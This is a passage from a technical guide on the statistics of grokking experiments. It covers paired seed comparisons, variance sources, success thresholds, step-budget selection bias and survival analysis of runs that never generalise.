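An ordinary test for two groups would treat these results as 600 independent runs and ignore that each seed appears twice. *McNemar's test* uses only the seeds whose outcome changed between thread counts. If the thread count has no effect on the grok rate, each of these seeds is equally likely to have gained or lost grokking.

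In 49 tosses, the chance of 21 or fewer heads is just under 20%. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the exact test doubles this probability, giving p = 0.39. A split at least this uneven would be common even if the thread count had no effect on the rate.

That does not prove the effect is zero. Ootani's 95% interval for the change in going from one thread to four ranges from a fall of 2.2 percentage points to a rise of 6.9, so a true rise from 25% to 31% would fit the data. With 49 changed seeds, the test reaches p < 0.05 only if they split 17 to 32 or more unevenly.

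McNemar's test has very little power with ten paired seeds. If five seeds change, all in the same direction, p is 0.06, so a significant result requires at least six of the ten to change in the same direction.

Ootani also compared a CPU with a GPU on the same task, using 100 seeds and a decay of 0.1. The totals were 86 on the CPU and 85 on the GPU, but 19 seeds changed outcome between the two, ten one way and nine the other (p = 1).

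The seed still predicted much of the outcome when the thread count changed, but very little when the device changed. Of the 14 seeds that failed on the CPU, nine grokked on the GPU. The paper treats the two tests as showing much the same thing because 16% of outcomes changed in one and 19% in the other. But these percentages need different baselines, because if the seed had no influence, the thread test would produce about 115 changed outcomes on average and the device test about 25. The number of changed outcomes in the device test also depends on the success threshold, ranging from 8 to 23 for thresholds between 60% and 80%.

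### Three false leads

Ootani describes three conclusions that looked convincing at first and later failed:

- The network seemed unable to learn a × b + c × d modulo 10, because none of ten runs grokked when they trained on about 8% of the possible inputs.
- Changing the thread count seemed to lower the grok rate from 95% to 55%.
- Using a GPU seemed to lower it from 95% to 45%.

The paired tests contradict the thread and GPU claims. Ootani calls all three "single-run narratives", but a single run has no grok rate, and the paper does not give the number of runs behind these percentages. They could be the accuracies of individual networks. In the weight-decay sweep, networks were trained on 80 of the 100 input pairs and tested on the other 20, so test accuracy was always a multiple of 5%, as are all these percentages.

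Concluding that the network could not learn the task was a different kind of mistake, because the failures depended on the training settings. Ten failures out of ten are reasonable evidence of a low grok rate in that configuration, and more seeds would probably have confirmed it. But the network learned the task almost perfectly with 40% of the inputs for training, and Ootani reports that raising the decay also made grokking possible.

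This single-author study tested one very small network on one type of CPU and one GPU. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed changed only the data split and batch order. In the addition runs that the paper plots, held-out accuracy followed training accuracy quite closely, without the long delay that usually defines grokking. Ootani leaves open whether larger networks are equally sensitive to rounding.

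### Where the differences between runs come from

Like earlier work, *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) separates algorithmic randomness, such as the choice of initial weights, from implementation randomness, such as rounding in parallel calculations. Most grokking studies need to control four sources of randomness.

| Source | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Save the weights, or give them their own random number generator |
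| Data split | Save the list of training examples |
| Batch order | Give the data loader its own generator, or use all the data at every step |
| Numerical noise | Use the same hardware, software version and thread count, with deterministic operations switched on |

Changing the seed may not change every random part of training. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed set the initial weights but did not affect data shuffling, so all three runs in each group saw the examples in the same order. The paper acknowledges this and treats its reported spread as a lower bound.

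In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 100 small image classifiers for each. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 for batch order, 0.23 for random changes to the training images, and 0.22 for numerical noise from the GPU software. Varying all four at once gave 0.26. If the four sources acted independently, their variances would add, giving a standard deviation of about 0.47.

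To explain this, they changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The networks then varied almost as much as before, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. In one example, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.2 points after the first pass through the data and by 10 points after the third. Training magnified any small difference, so its source hardly mattered. The effect appeared in networks with just one hidden layer but not in linear models.

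Summers and Dinneen did not vary the data split. Bouthillier and colleagues varied it in five tasks, with 200 runs per source of variation, and found that it was the largest source. Initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance as the data split, and about as much as batch order. Part of the variation between splits came from testing on different examples, since the variation was close to what they would expect from the limited size of the test sets. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) also reports more variation between data splits than between batch orders, but used only three splits.

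Later studies of larger models also find that the sources of variation overlap. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a language model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five models, which is too few to rank the sources.

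Numerical noise does not always matter as much as Summers and Dinneen found. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained image generators and scored them by how closely the statistics of their images matched those of real ones. They repeated one run 24 times with every seed fixed, leaving only the noise from using several GPUs. The final weights typically differed by 5 to 6%, but the standard deviation of the score was only 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the seeds varied. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why numerical noise mattered less here. A researcher can check how much it matters in a new setup by training a few networks twice with identical seeds.

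Holding a source fixed makes the runs look more consistent, but it can make the estimate for the wider population worse. If every run uses the same data split, and that split happens to be easy, all the results are too high together. Bouthillier and colleagues express this as a correlation r between runs. For k runs with individual variance s², the variance of their average is:

s²/k + r × s² × (k − 1)/k

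More runs shrink the first term but not the second. If r is 0.1, an average over 300 runs is about as precise as an average over ten independent ones. In their experiments, averaging over runs that varied only the initial weights was never more precise than averaging about two runs of an ideal procedure that varied everything and repeated the search for good settings each time. A grokking study that reuses one data split has the same problem if its claim covers other splits.

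### What pairing removes

Paired runs share a seed but differ in the setting under study. If some data splits make grokking easier at both low and high weight decay, this shared effect cancels out of the difference between the two grok rates. In general, the variance of a difference between two results is the sum of their variances minus twice the covariance of the results, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together.

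In the thread test, pairing reduced the 95% margin on the difference to about ±4.6 percentage points, compared with ±7.0 for two separate groups of 300. Getting the same precision without pairing would have taken about 700 seeds for each thread count. In the device test, where the seed predicted much less, pairing reduced the margin only from ±9.8 to ±8.5.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing runs whenever possible. For each pair, the researcher draws a new set of seeds and uses it for both runs, so the sources of variation differ between pairs but match within each pair. The analysis must also keep the pairs together, or the precision gained by pairing is lost.

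Pairing does not remove numerical noise, because rounding errors can differ between two runs with the same seed. It also helps less when the networks have different shapes. The same seed produces different initial weights in a network of width 256 and one of width 512, so these runs may share only their data split and batch order. Even the batch order can differ if one generator supplies all the random numbers, because the wider network uses more of them before shuffling starts. Using separate generators for initialization and shuffling prevents this.

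Pairing also doesn't correct for differences in equipment. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different GPU models and different versions of the same software. If all the low-decay runs use one machine and all the high-decay runs use another, matching the seeds cannot separate the effect of decay from the effect of the machine, so both runs in a pair should use the same machine.

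Pairing also leaves the grok rate in each configuration as uncertain as before, because it adds no new seeds.

### How much seeds matter in different tasks

Other studies are an unreliable guide to how much seeds will matter in a new one. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on addition modulo 113 and on the Ising task from physics. In the Ising task, the network is given a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, and must classify the grid's phase as ordered or disordered. For both tasks, they multiplied the initial weights by different factors to move between ordinary learning and grokking.

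For addition, every seed reached 100% accuracy and the final losses were within 5% of each other. For the Ising task, final accuracies were within 5%, but losses could differ by more than 50%, and one seed repeatedly failed to grok as the initial weights were scaled by larger factors. Because these failures came from the same seed, they are not independent evidence of how often grokking fails. In a paired comparison of two factors, that seed would fail at both and add nothing to the difference.

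The paper's main text gives five seeds for the Ising task and ten for addition, but the appendix captions give the reverse. One failure in ten runs gives a Wilson interval of 60 to 98% for the grok rate, while one failure in five gives 38 to 96%. For addition, where every run succeeded, the lower limit is 72% if there were ten runs and 57% if there were five.

The Ising and addition networks differed in architecture and training set size as well as task. The Ising networks were convolutional, a design for images, and trained on 300 examples. The addition networks had a single hidden layer and trained on 8,938 examples, 70% of the table. Ootani's addition networks used a much smaller table and a different architecture, and only about a quarter of seeds grokked at a decay of 0.01. A pilot with perhaps 20 seeds and a few exact repeats in the planned configuration is therefore a better basis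 for choosing the number of runs than a published result for the same task.

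## How success thresholds and step budgets select networks

A grok rate depends on what researchers count as grokking. They must choose a *success threshold*, the accuracy a network has to reach on held-out pairs, and a *step budget*, the number of steps after which they stop a run. They must also decide whether the network has to keep that accuracy, whether it has to fit its training data first, and whether generalisation has to come after a delay. Researchers who study mechanisms often analyse only the runs that pass, so these choices also determine which networks they examine.

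### One run under three rules

Here is an invented run, with its accuracy at six checks:

| Step | 500 | 5,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Held-out accuracy | 2% | 4% | 96% | 98% | 88% | 100% |

Whether this run grokked depends on the rule and on when training stops:

| Rule | Stop at 15,000 | Stop at 20,000 | Stop at 30,000 |
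|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy reaches 95% at any check | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Final training and held-out accuracy both exceed 90% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Final held-out accuracy is 100% | Fail | Fail | Pass |

With a budget of 5,000 steps, the run fails all three rules. Another network that fitted its training data at step 500, reached 100% held-out accuracy at step 600 and stayed there would pass all three, even though it generalised with almost no delay. So none of these rules separates grokking from ordinary learning.

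### How much the accuracy level matters

The exact threshold makes little difference when held-out accuracy jumps from near zero to near 100%. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, counted the successes among 356 completed runs on modular addition and division at four thresholds, and found 301 at 85%, 300 at 90%, 297 at 95% and 287 at 99%. Raising the threshold from 85% to 99% therefore changed the status of only 14 runs.

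The threshold had more effect on the estimates of what speeds up grokking. In Kataria's fitted formula, doubling the share of data used for training made networks grok about 4.4 times as fast with the 85% threshold, but 3.7 times as fast with the 99% threshold. Doubling the width shortened the time to grok by 18% with the lower threshold and 12% with the higher one, though the width estimates are too uncertain to conclude much from that difference.

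Thresholds matter more when many networks end up partly right. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, raising the threshold from 70% to 80% lowered the grok rate from 90% to 70% at a weight decay of 0.1 and from 27% to 17% at 0.01, but left it at 20% without decay. Compared with no decay, the smaller decay looks slightly helpful at the 70% threshold and slightly harmful at 80%. These networks had only 20 held-out pairs, so the two thresholds differ by two correct answers.

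At the other extreme, Zhong and colleagues set a threshold of 100%. They held out about 696 pairs and excluded from their main analysis any network that got one of them wrong at the end of training. This rule could favour one mechanism over another. The pizza mechanism relies on the average of two input points on a circle. When the points are nearly opposite each other, their average is close to the centre, which makes the answer hard to read. Their example network compensated with extra circles, and removing these lowered its accuracy from 100% to 99.7%, or about two errors in 696 pairs. A pizza network that had lost its extra circles during training would probably fail the rule, even though its mechanism was easy to recognise. Zhong and colleagues do not report that this happened, but a study could check by repeating its analysis with a threshold of 99%.

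### First, best and final accuracy

A first-crossing rule counts a run as successful as soon as it reaches the threshold. A best-value rule selects the same runs if it uses the same threshold and the same checks. A final-value rule can select different runs, because networks sometimes lose what they have learned.

*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) describes five networks, trained with the Muon optimiser, that lost accuracy after appearing to succeed. Each had held at least 95% accuracy for six checks in a row. Training and test accuracy later both fell below 90%, for the first time between steps 16,056 and 18,069. A first-crossing rule would count all five networks as successes despite the later collapses. Under a final-value rule, the result would depend on whether training stopped before, during or after a collapse.

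Checks that are too far apart can also miss a collapse. In one of the five networks, the first collapse was so brief that checks every 100 steps missed it. The reported time to grok also depends on how the researchers define the crossing. If they require six good checks in a row, 100 steps apart, reporting the last check instead of the first makes the time 500 steps later.

Networks are more likely to cross a low threshold only temporarily. Pracher and colleagues used the first crossing of 10% for their simpler networks but 80% for their transformers, which often fell back after crossing 10%.

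Studies can avoid choosing a single value. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) records three outcomes: the first check above 95%, the first check after which accuracy stays above 95% for the rest of the run, and whether the final accuracy is above 95%. Together, these distinguish networks that never generalised from those that generalised and relapsed. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) uses the first crossing of 95% as the time to grok but includes a run only if its final accuracy is at least 95%. Its timing results therefore exclude networks that grokked but ended below 95%.

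### Requiring a delay

Many success rules do not test for the delay that defines grokking. The table compares the rules in five studies.

| Study | Held-out accuracy | Value used | Training accuracy | Minimum delay | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 100% | Final | No requirement | None | 20,000 epochs |
| Kataria | Above 95% | First crossing | No requirement | None | 150,000 steps |
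| *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* | At least 70% | Best | No requirement | None | 1,200 to 1,500 epochs |
| Sager and colleagues | Above 95% | First crossing | Must reach 100% first | 500 epochs | Varies, often 15,000 or 20,000 epochs |
| Pracher and colleagues | Above 90% | Final | Above 90% at the end | None | 24,000 steps, or 60,000 for transformers |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Every study in the table except *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* uses all the training pairs at every step, so an epoch equals one step. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, an epoch on the addition task took five steps.

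Only Sager and colleagues' rule excludes networks that generalised almost at once. Zhong and colleagues did not need to require a delay, because they wanted to know which algorithm successful networks use, not how they learned it. The other three papers count any run that meets their criteria as grokking, so their grok rates can include networks that generalised without a delay.

In Kataria's study, the gap between fitting the training data and generalising ranged from 100 steps to over 100,000. When Kataria tracked the weights of 20 runs, six had a trivial gap or none. Kataria chose these runs in set proportions from fast, medium and slow ones, so 30% is not an estimate for the whole study. But the reported grok rate clearly includes some networks that generalised without a meaningful delay.

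The addition networks in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* had no long delay between fitting the training pairs and generalizing, but they were slow to learn anything. For the first few hundred epochs, the loss on both training and held-out pairs stayed at about 2.30, the value for guessing evenly among ten answers, and then both fell. The paper's grok rates are therefore better read as rates of successful learning.

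A minimum delay removes such cases, but the cut-off is arbitrary. Sager and colleagues trained three networks with deep feedback control, a learning rule that uses a feedback controller to push the outputs towards their targets. The delays were 520, 600 and 610 epochs, so all three just passed the 500-epoch minimum but would have counted as not grokking with a minimum of 650. Their networks trained with the LARS optimiser had recorded delays of 500 to 650 epochs, based on checks 50 epochs apart. Each of the two crossings could have happened up to 50 epochs before the check that recorded it, so a recorded delay of 500 could be from about 450 to 550.

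A cut-off chosen after seeing the results can also make it hard to tell the behaviour being studied from the effect of a training setting. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) separates grokking from early generalisation by the step at which a run first reaches 99% accuracy. Runs with a weight decay of 2 reached it by about step 1,500 on average, and runs with a decay of 1 by about step 3,400. The paper places its cut-off between the two groups and acknowledges that the choice was post hoc. This cut-off separates every successful run with a decay of 1 from every run with a decay of 2, so a method that appears to detect grokking in these runs might only be detecting the weight decay.

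A safer approach is to report the delay for every run and give the grok rate with and without a minimum delay. A minimum proportional to the number of steps a network took to fit its training data may also be easier to defend than a fixed one, because a delay of 500 steps is long for a network that took 100 steps but short for one that took 5,000.

### When training stops

A network that would eventually succeed counts as a failure if the step budget runs out first. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), 11 of 16 networks trained on 30% of the data grokked within a budget of about 40,000 epochs, the first at epoch 28,861 and the last at 37,838. With a budget of 28,000 epochs, the grok rate would have been zero instead of 69%. According to the paper, more of the remaining five might have grokked with a larger budget.

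The budget also limits claims about settings in which networks fail. Kataria concludes that a weight decay below about 1 suppresses generalisation "regardless of training duration", but every run had the same budget of 150,000 steps, and some networks with a decay of 0.1 did generalise. At a learning rate of 0.001, 150,000 steps is 15 decay timescales with a decay of 0.1 and 150 with a decay of 1, so a longer budget might have lowered the weight decay needed for generalisation.

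Some researchers stop each run as soon as it succeeds, which saves computation. Most of the sweeps in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* ended a run once training and test accuracy both exceeded 99%, though early stopping was off for the runs used to study the networks' internal representations. Stopping at success hides any later drop in accuracy. It also means comparing networks trained for different numbers of steps, which matters if the mechanism keeps changing. Zhong and colleagues followed one transformer with ordinary attention and saw a pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared. If they had stopped early, they might have described the same run differently.

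### Fast mechanisms and slow ones

Selection by speed matters most when different mechanisms take different times to form. Suppose that half of all runs would eventually form mechanism A and the other half mechanism B, with a median time to grok of 10,000 steps for A and 40,000 for B. Both times are lognormally distributed, and the standard deviation of their natural logarithm is ln 2, so one standard deviation is a factor of two. About two thirds of the A runs then take between 5,000 and 20,000 steps, and the same share of the B runs take between 20,000 and 80,000.

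The share of runs that finish within a budget T is Φ(log₂(T/median)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A budget of 20,000 is one standard deviation above the median for A, so 84% of A runs finish. It is one standard deviation below the median for B, so 16% of B runs finish. Since the two groups started out the same size, A makes up 84% of the successes.

| Step budget | A runs that succeed | B runs that succeed | Overall grok rate | A's share of successes |
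|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 2% | 26% | 96% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 40,000 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 66% |
| 80,000 | 99.9% | 84% | 92% | 54% |
| 160,000 | Almost 100% | 98% | 99% | 51% |

A researcher who used a 20,000-step budget and counted mechanisms only among the successful networks would conclude that A is about five times as common as B, even though the two are equally common in the full population.

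Running more seeds makes this bias more misleading, because the extra runs come from the same procedure and lose their slow networks in the same way, while the confidence interval narrows. With 20 runs, about ten succeed, and if eight of those use A, the 95% interval for A's share is 49 to 94%, which just includes the true share of 50% among all networks. With 2,000 runs, about 1,000 succeed and the interval shrinks to 82 to 86%. This is a precise estimate of A's share among fast networks, but anyone who mistakes it for the share among all networks will be confident in a wrong answer.

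The step budget also distorts training times. Among the runs that succeed within 20,000 steps, the median time to success is about 8,700 steps for A and 15,100 for B. B takes four times as long as A, but it appears to take less than twice as long because only its fastest runs succeed within the budget.

The same problem affects comparisons between two settings. Suppose doubling the weight decay halves the number of steps each run takes to grok and leaves its mechanism unchanged. With a budget of 20,000 steps, A's share of the successes falls from 84% to 66%, just as it would if the budget had doubled. Stronger decay would seem to make networks more likely to learn B, when it only let more of the B runs finish in time.

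The example assumes that each run's final mechanism is fixed from the start, so it does not cover networks that change mechanism during training. But a budget can produce the same kind of error in a real study. Sager and colleagues found that, of the eight optimisers they compared with Adam, only Nero spread the computation across nearly all the neurons. The Nero networks generalised 4,450 to 7,000 epochs after fitting the training data. A budget of 4,000 epochs would have excluded all of them, leaving only optimisers that produced concentrated networks. The budget would have hidden Nero's effect because Nero happened to be slow. Spread-out networks are not always slow, since those trained with deep feedback control had short delays between fitting the training data and generalising.

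Extending the step budget is the most direct remedy if enough compute is available, because A's share of the successes approaches its true share as the grok rate approaches 100%. The next section covers statistical methods for runs that remain unfinished.

### Schedules tied to the budget

Extending the step budget gives a clean comparison only if the longer run begins exactly like the shorter one. With a constant learning rate, the first 20,000 steps of an 80,000-step run match a 20,000-step run from the same seed, apart from numerical noise, so one long run shows what would have happened under every shorter budget. The same is true if the learning rate rises over a fixed number of steps at the start and then stays constant, as in Power and colleagues' experiments.

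A schedule that stretches with the run breaks this match. Take a linear decline from 0.001 to zero, with decoupled weight decay of 1:

| | 20,000-step run | 80,000-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate at step 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.000875 |
| Learning rate at step 20,000 | 0 | 0.00075 |
| Decay timescales completed by step 20,000 | 10 | 17.5 |

By step 20,000, the weights have been shrinking for 17.5 timescales in the longer run but only ten in the shorter one. A network that groks after 15 timescales would grok at about step 16,800 in the longer run and never in the shorter one. The same seed would therefore count as a success if a researcher stopped the longer run at step 20,000, but as a failure if the researcher had planned a 20,000-step run. This example simplifies by assuming that grokking depends only on the number of timescales, but the two learning rates differ from the second step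 onwards regardless.

The shorter run can also pass when the longer one fails. Large steps can make accuracy fluctuate, and the fluctuations often shrink as the learning rate falls. At step 20,000, a short run whose learning rate has finished falling might therefore pass a final-value rule, while the longer run, still taking large steps, happens to dip below the threshold.

With such a schedule, 20,000 steps and 80,000 steps are different training settings, and comparing them tests length and learning rate together. A study of the budget alone should keep the learning rate constant. If the study needs the decline, researchers can either train a separate run for each length, preferably with the same seeds, or train one long run at a constant rate, save a copy at each length of interest, and continue each copy through a short decline. The copies share their early training, so they don't count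 as independent runs.

### When it is right to exclude failures

Excluding failed runs is often reasonable. A network that gets most held-out sums wrong has not learned modular addition, so it makes little sense to ask which algorithm it uses to add. Zhong and colleagues left out failed runs, but this does not weaken their counterexample to the claim that successful networks always use the clock algorithm.

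A conclusion about selected networks has to state the threshold, the value used and the budget, not just call the networks "successful". In the two-mechanism example, 84% of the networks that generalised within 20,000 steps used A. It would be false to say that 84% of all networks use A, or that 84% of networks that can generalise use A, because most of the B networks would have generalised with more time.

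Researchers also need to be careful when they compare conditional shares across settings. Zhong and colleagues changed how much of the transformer's attention depended on the input, and found mostly pizza networks when little of it did and mostly clock networks when most of it did. They removed runs below 100% accuracy and report that most runs reached it. Removing these runs could not have produced such a clear change if they were rare at every setting, but it could have moved the apparent boundary between pizza and clock networks if they were common at some settings, as in the example with doubled weight decay. Readers would need the number of runs excluded at each setting to know which is the case.

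### Can the metric create the jump?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that an apparently sudden new ability can come from the way researchers score the model. For example, if a ten-digit answer counts as correct only when every digit is right, steady improvement on single digits looks like a sudden jump in whole answers. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets 0.1% of answers right. At 90% per digit, it gets 35% of answers right, and at 99% per digit, it gets 90% right.

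Answers in modular arithmetic experiments are usually a single symbol, so errors do not multiply in this way. But accuracy still does not show gradual progress, because the network gives its highest-scoring answer. The *margin* is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong one. The network is wrong as long as the margin is negative, so an improvement from −1 to −0.1 does not change accuracy.

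Suppose the average margin on held-out pairs rises steadily from −1 at the start to +1 at step 20,000, and each pair's margin stays within 0.05 of the average. Every margin then crosses zero between steps 9,500 and 10,500. Accuracy is zero at step 9,000 and 100% at step 11,000, although the average margin rose at the same speed throughout. In Pracher and colleagues' theory of grokking, the network's useful features grow smoothly, and accuracy rises sharply because the margins of many held-out pairs cross zero at about the same time. Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of the clock forming gradually while held-out accuracy was still flat.

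*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* responds to Schaeffer and colleagues by counting its successes again at thresholds of 60%, 70% and 80%, and most of its conclusions hold. This is a useful check on the threshold, but it cannot show whether the jump in accuracy comes from the metric, because all three counts use the same accuracy curves. The paper's loss curves are better evidence. Loss depends on the probability the network gives to the correct answer, so it can fall before any answer changes. In these networks it stayed flat and then dropped, which suggests that their learning did speed up suddenly. Training loss also stayed flat, so the curves are not evidence about a delay between memorising and generalising.

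The delay in grokking is harder to attribute to the choice of metric than the sharpness is. Researchers score training and held-out pairs in the same way, yet for thousands of steps the network answers only the training pairs correctly. A smoother metric might show that progress on the held-out pairs began much earlier, but the network's answers to them would still be wrong. The time to grok therefore measures when those answers become correct, which can be long after the mechanism starts to form.

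A population study can save accuracy, loss and average margin at every check, for both training and held-out pairs. These records take up very little space and let other researchers apply a different success rule without retraining the networks.

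## Analysing results when some runs never generalised

Even with a generous step budget, a study usually ends with some runs that have not generalised. If a network has not grokked by step 20,000, it will either take more than 20,000 steps or never grok. Averaging the time to grok over the successful runs and reporting the others only as a count, as Manir and Rupa do, leaves this information out of the average and makes grokking look faster than it is.

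*Survival analysis* is the branch of statistics that deals with such data. Medical researchers use it to analyse how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of the study. Computer scientists have the same problem when they stop slow programs early, because the recorded run times are then only lower limits. *Run2Survive* (2020), for example, uses survival analysis to choose between algorithms when some run times were cut off in this way.

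### Ten runs with a 20,000-step budget

Suppose six of ten runs grok, at 4,000, 6,000, 8,000, 10,000, 14,000 and 18,000 steps. The other four have not grokked when training stops at step 20,000. These four runs are *censored*, because we know only a lower limit on their time to grok. Stopping every unfinished run at the same time is called administrative censoring. *KAPLAN* (2026), a paper on survival models, describes it as a standard feature of clinical data.

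The *survival function* S(t) is the share of runs that have not grokked by step t. (The name comes from medicine. Here, a run "survives" by failing to generalise.) The *Kaplan-Meier* method estimates this share from the data. The estimate starts at 100% and is multiplied by 1 − d/n at each step where any runs grok. In this formula, d is the number of runs that grok at that step, and n is the number that were still training and had not grokked just before it.

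| Step | Runs still waiting (n) | Factor | Estimated share not yet grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 6,000 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 7 | 6/7 | 60% |
| 14,000 | 6 | 5/6 | 50% |
| 18,000 | 5 | 4/5 | 40% |

The estimated median time to grok is 14,000 steps, the first step by which half of the runs have grokked. The mean for the six runs that grokked is only 10,000 steps.

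Simple counting would give the same curve here, because no run stopped early. The method is useful when runs stop at different times, as in *Too much information* (2022), which applies it to programs that search for solutions to logic formulas. Suppose one of the four unfinished runs had crashed at step 9,000. It would count towards n only up to step 8,000, so n would be 6 at step 10,000, 5 at step 14,000 and 4 at step 18,000. The final estimate of the share that has not grokked would be 0.7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.35, which gives a grok rate of 65%. Discarding the crashed run would give 67%, and counting it as a failure would give 60%.

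This calculation assumes that the crashed run had the same chance of generalising as the runs that continued. More generally, *NeuralSurv* (2025) states that the censoring time must be independent of the event time among cases with the same known characteristics. A fixed step budget or a random machine failure meets this condition, but stopping runs because their held-out loss looks hopeless does not. The Kaplan-Meier method would then assume that the stopped runs were as likely to grok as the others, and the estimated grok rate would be too high.

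Accuracy checks create another kind of uncertainty, because they show only that a network crossed the threshold at some point since the previous check. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) calls this interval censoring. It matters little when the gaps between checks are short compared with the times to grok.

### Fitting a model to all ten runs

The Kaplan-Meier curve ends at step 20,000, when four runs had still not grokked, so it can't give a mean time to grok. Estimating the mean requires a model of what happens after that step. The simplest is the exponential model, in which a run that has not yet grokked always has the same chance of grokking in the next step. This chance per unit of time is the *hazard*, h. With time in thousands of steps, the model gives S(t) = e^(−ht) and a mean time to grok of 1/h.

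To estimate h, the researcher chooses the value that makes the observed results most probable. A run that grokked at time t contributes h × e^(−ht), the probability density of grokking at that moment. A run that was still unfinished at 20,000 steps contributes S(20) = e^(−20h), the probability of lasting that long without grokking. Multiplying the ten contributions gives the *likelihood*:

h⁶ × e^(−140h)

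The 140 is the total waiting time in thousands of steps, of which 60 comes from the successes and 80 from the unfinished runs. The likelihood is highest at h = 6/140, so the estimated mean is 140/6, or about 23,300 steps. With only six successes, a rough 95% interval runs from 10,500 to 52,000 steps.

The *Weibull* model allows the hazard to rise or fall over time. Its survival function is e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the timescale. The hazard rises if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1, and is constant if k = 1, which is the exponential model. Fitted to the same ten runs, the Weibull model gives k of about 1.56 and a mean of about 18,400 steps.

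| Summary of the ten runs | Steps | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the successes | 10,000 | The question is only about runs that finish within the budget |
| Mean with 20,000 entered for unfinished runs | 14,000 | The question is how long runs wait within the budget |
| Kaplan-Meier median | 14,000 | Censoring is unrelated to the time to grok |
| Exponential mean | 23,300 | The hazard is constant and every run eventually groks |
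| Weibull mean | 18,400 | The hazard follows a power of time and every run eventually groks |

The median is about 16,200 steps under both the exponential and Weibull models, although the means differ by almost 5,000. The median lies within the observed period, but the means depend on how long the four unfinished runs would have taken, which was not observed. The median is therefore the safer summary when more than half of the runs grok. When fewer than half do, researchers can report the share that grokked by a stated step.

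### Runs that can never grok

*SAFE* (2018), a model for detecting fraud early, defines a censored case as one in which the event will occur later. But a network that hasn't grokked when training stops may never grok. If some runs would never grok, the mean time to grok for the whole population is infinite, and the exponential and Weibull means above are wrong. The Kaplan-Meier curve is still correct up to step 20,000, because it describes only how many runs have grokked so far.

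A *cure model* adds the share of runs that can grok, c, as another unknown. A success then contributes c times the usual density, and an unfinished run contributes (1 − c) + c × S(t), because it may be unable to grok or just slow. We cannot distinguish these possibilities with ten runs, because the results would look much the same whether all ten networks could grok and four were slow, or only six could grok.

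A longer budget can help test whether the exponential model fits. Suppose the four unfinished runs continue to step 100,000 and still do not grok. Under the model fitted at step 20,000, each had a 3% chance of lasting the extra 80,000 steps without grokking, and the chance that all four would is about one in a million. Refitting the model would raise the mean from 23,300 to 76,700 steps. When an estimate keeps growing with the budget, the model probably does not fit. A curve that stays flat over a long period suggests that some runs may never grok.

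The theory of Pracher and colleagues gives one reason to expect both kinds of unfinished run. In their simplified equations, the strength of a useful feature grows towards a ceiling of √(λ² + A) − λ, where λ is a rescaled weight decay and A combines the feature's importance with how readily it grows. The network generalises when the strength passes a threshold. If A is 1 and the threshold is 0.6, the ceiling is 0.90 at λ = 0.1, 0.62 at λ = 0.5 and 0.57 at λ = 0.6. The first network passes the threshold if it trains for long enough, the second passes it only when close to its ceiling, and the third can never pass it.

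In this theory, a run with very weak decay fails because it needs more time, but one with very strong decay would never generalise however long it trained. The theory's curves match the map of 7,560 networks fairly well, but Pracher and colleagues fitted the constants to the observed boundaries rather than measuring them separately. The theory also models one feature at a time and assumes squared error, so it can't reliably classify an individual unfinished run in another setup.

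### Diverged runs

Some runs *diverge*, which means they end because training becomes unstable and the weights or the loss grow without limit. A diverged run will not grok later, so divergence is a *competing outcome*, and it would be a mistake to treat the run as censored at the step where it diverged.

Suppose two of the four unfinished runs in the example had diverged at step 5,000. Treating them as censored removes them from n, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share not grokked becomes 0.9 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 26%. This implies a grok rate of 74%, although only six of the ten runs grokked. The 74% is an estimate of the grok rate if no runs diverged, and it assumes that the two diverged runs would otherwise have grokked at the same rate as the others.

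The *cumulative incidence* avoids this error. It is a running total. At each step where runs grok, the total increases by d/n times the share of all runs that had neither grokked nor diverged before that step. Each success in the example adds 10 percentage points, for a total of 60%. Another 20% of runs diverged, and the remaining 20% were unfinished.

A comparison of learning rates should report all three shares for each rate. A higher rate can make the surviving runs grok sooner while causing more runs to diverge. If the researcher drops the diverged runs, the results show only the faster grokking.

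### Kataria's 384 configurations

Kataria tried to predict the time to grok from the training settings. The networks had two hidden layers and learned addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. The study used every combination of these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Task | Addition, division |
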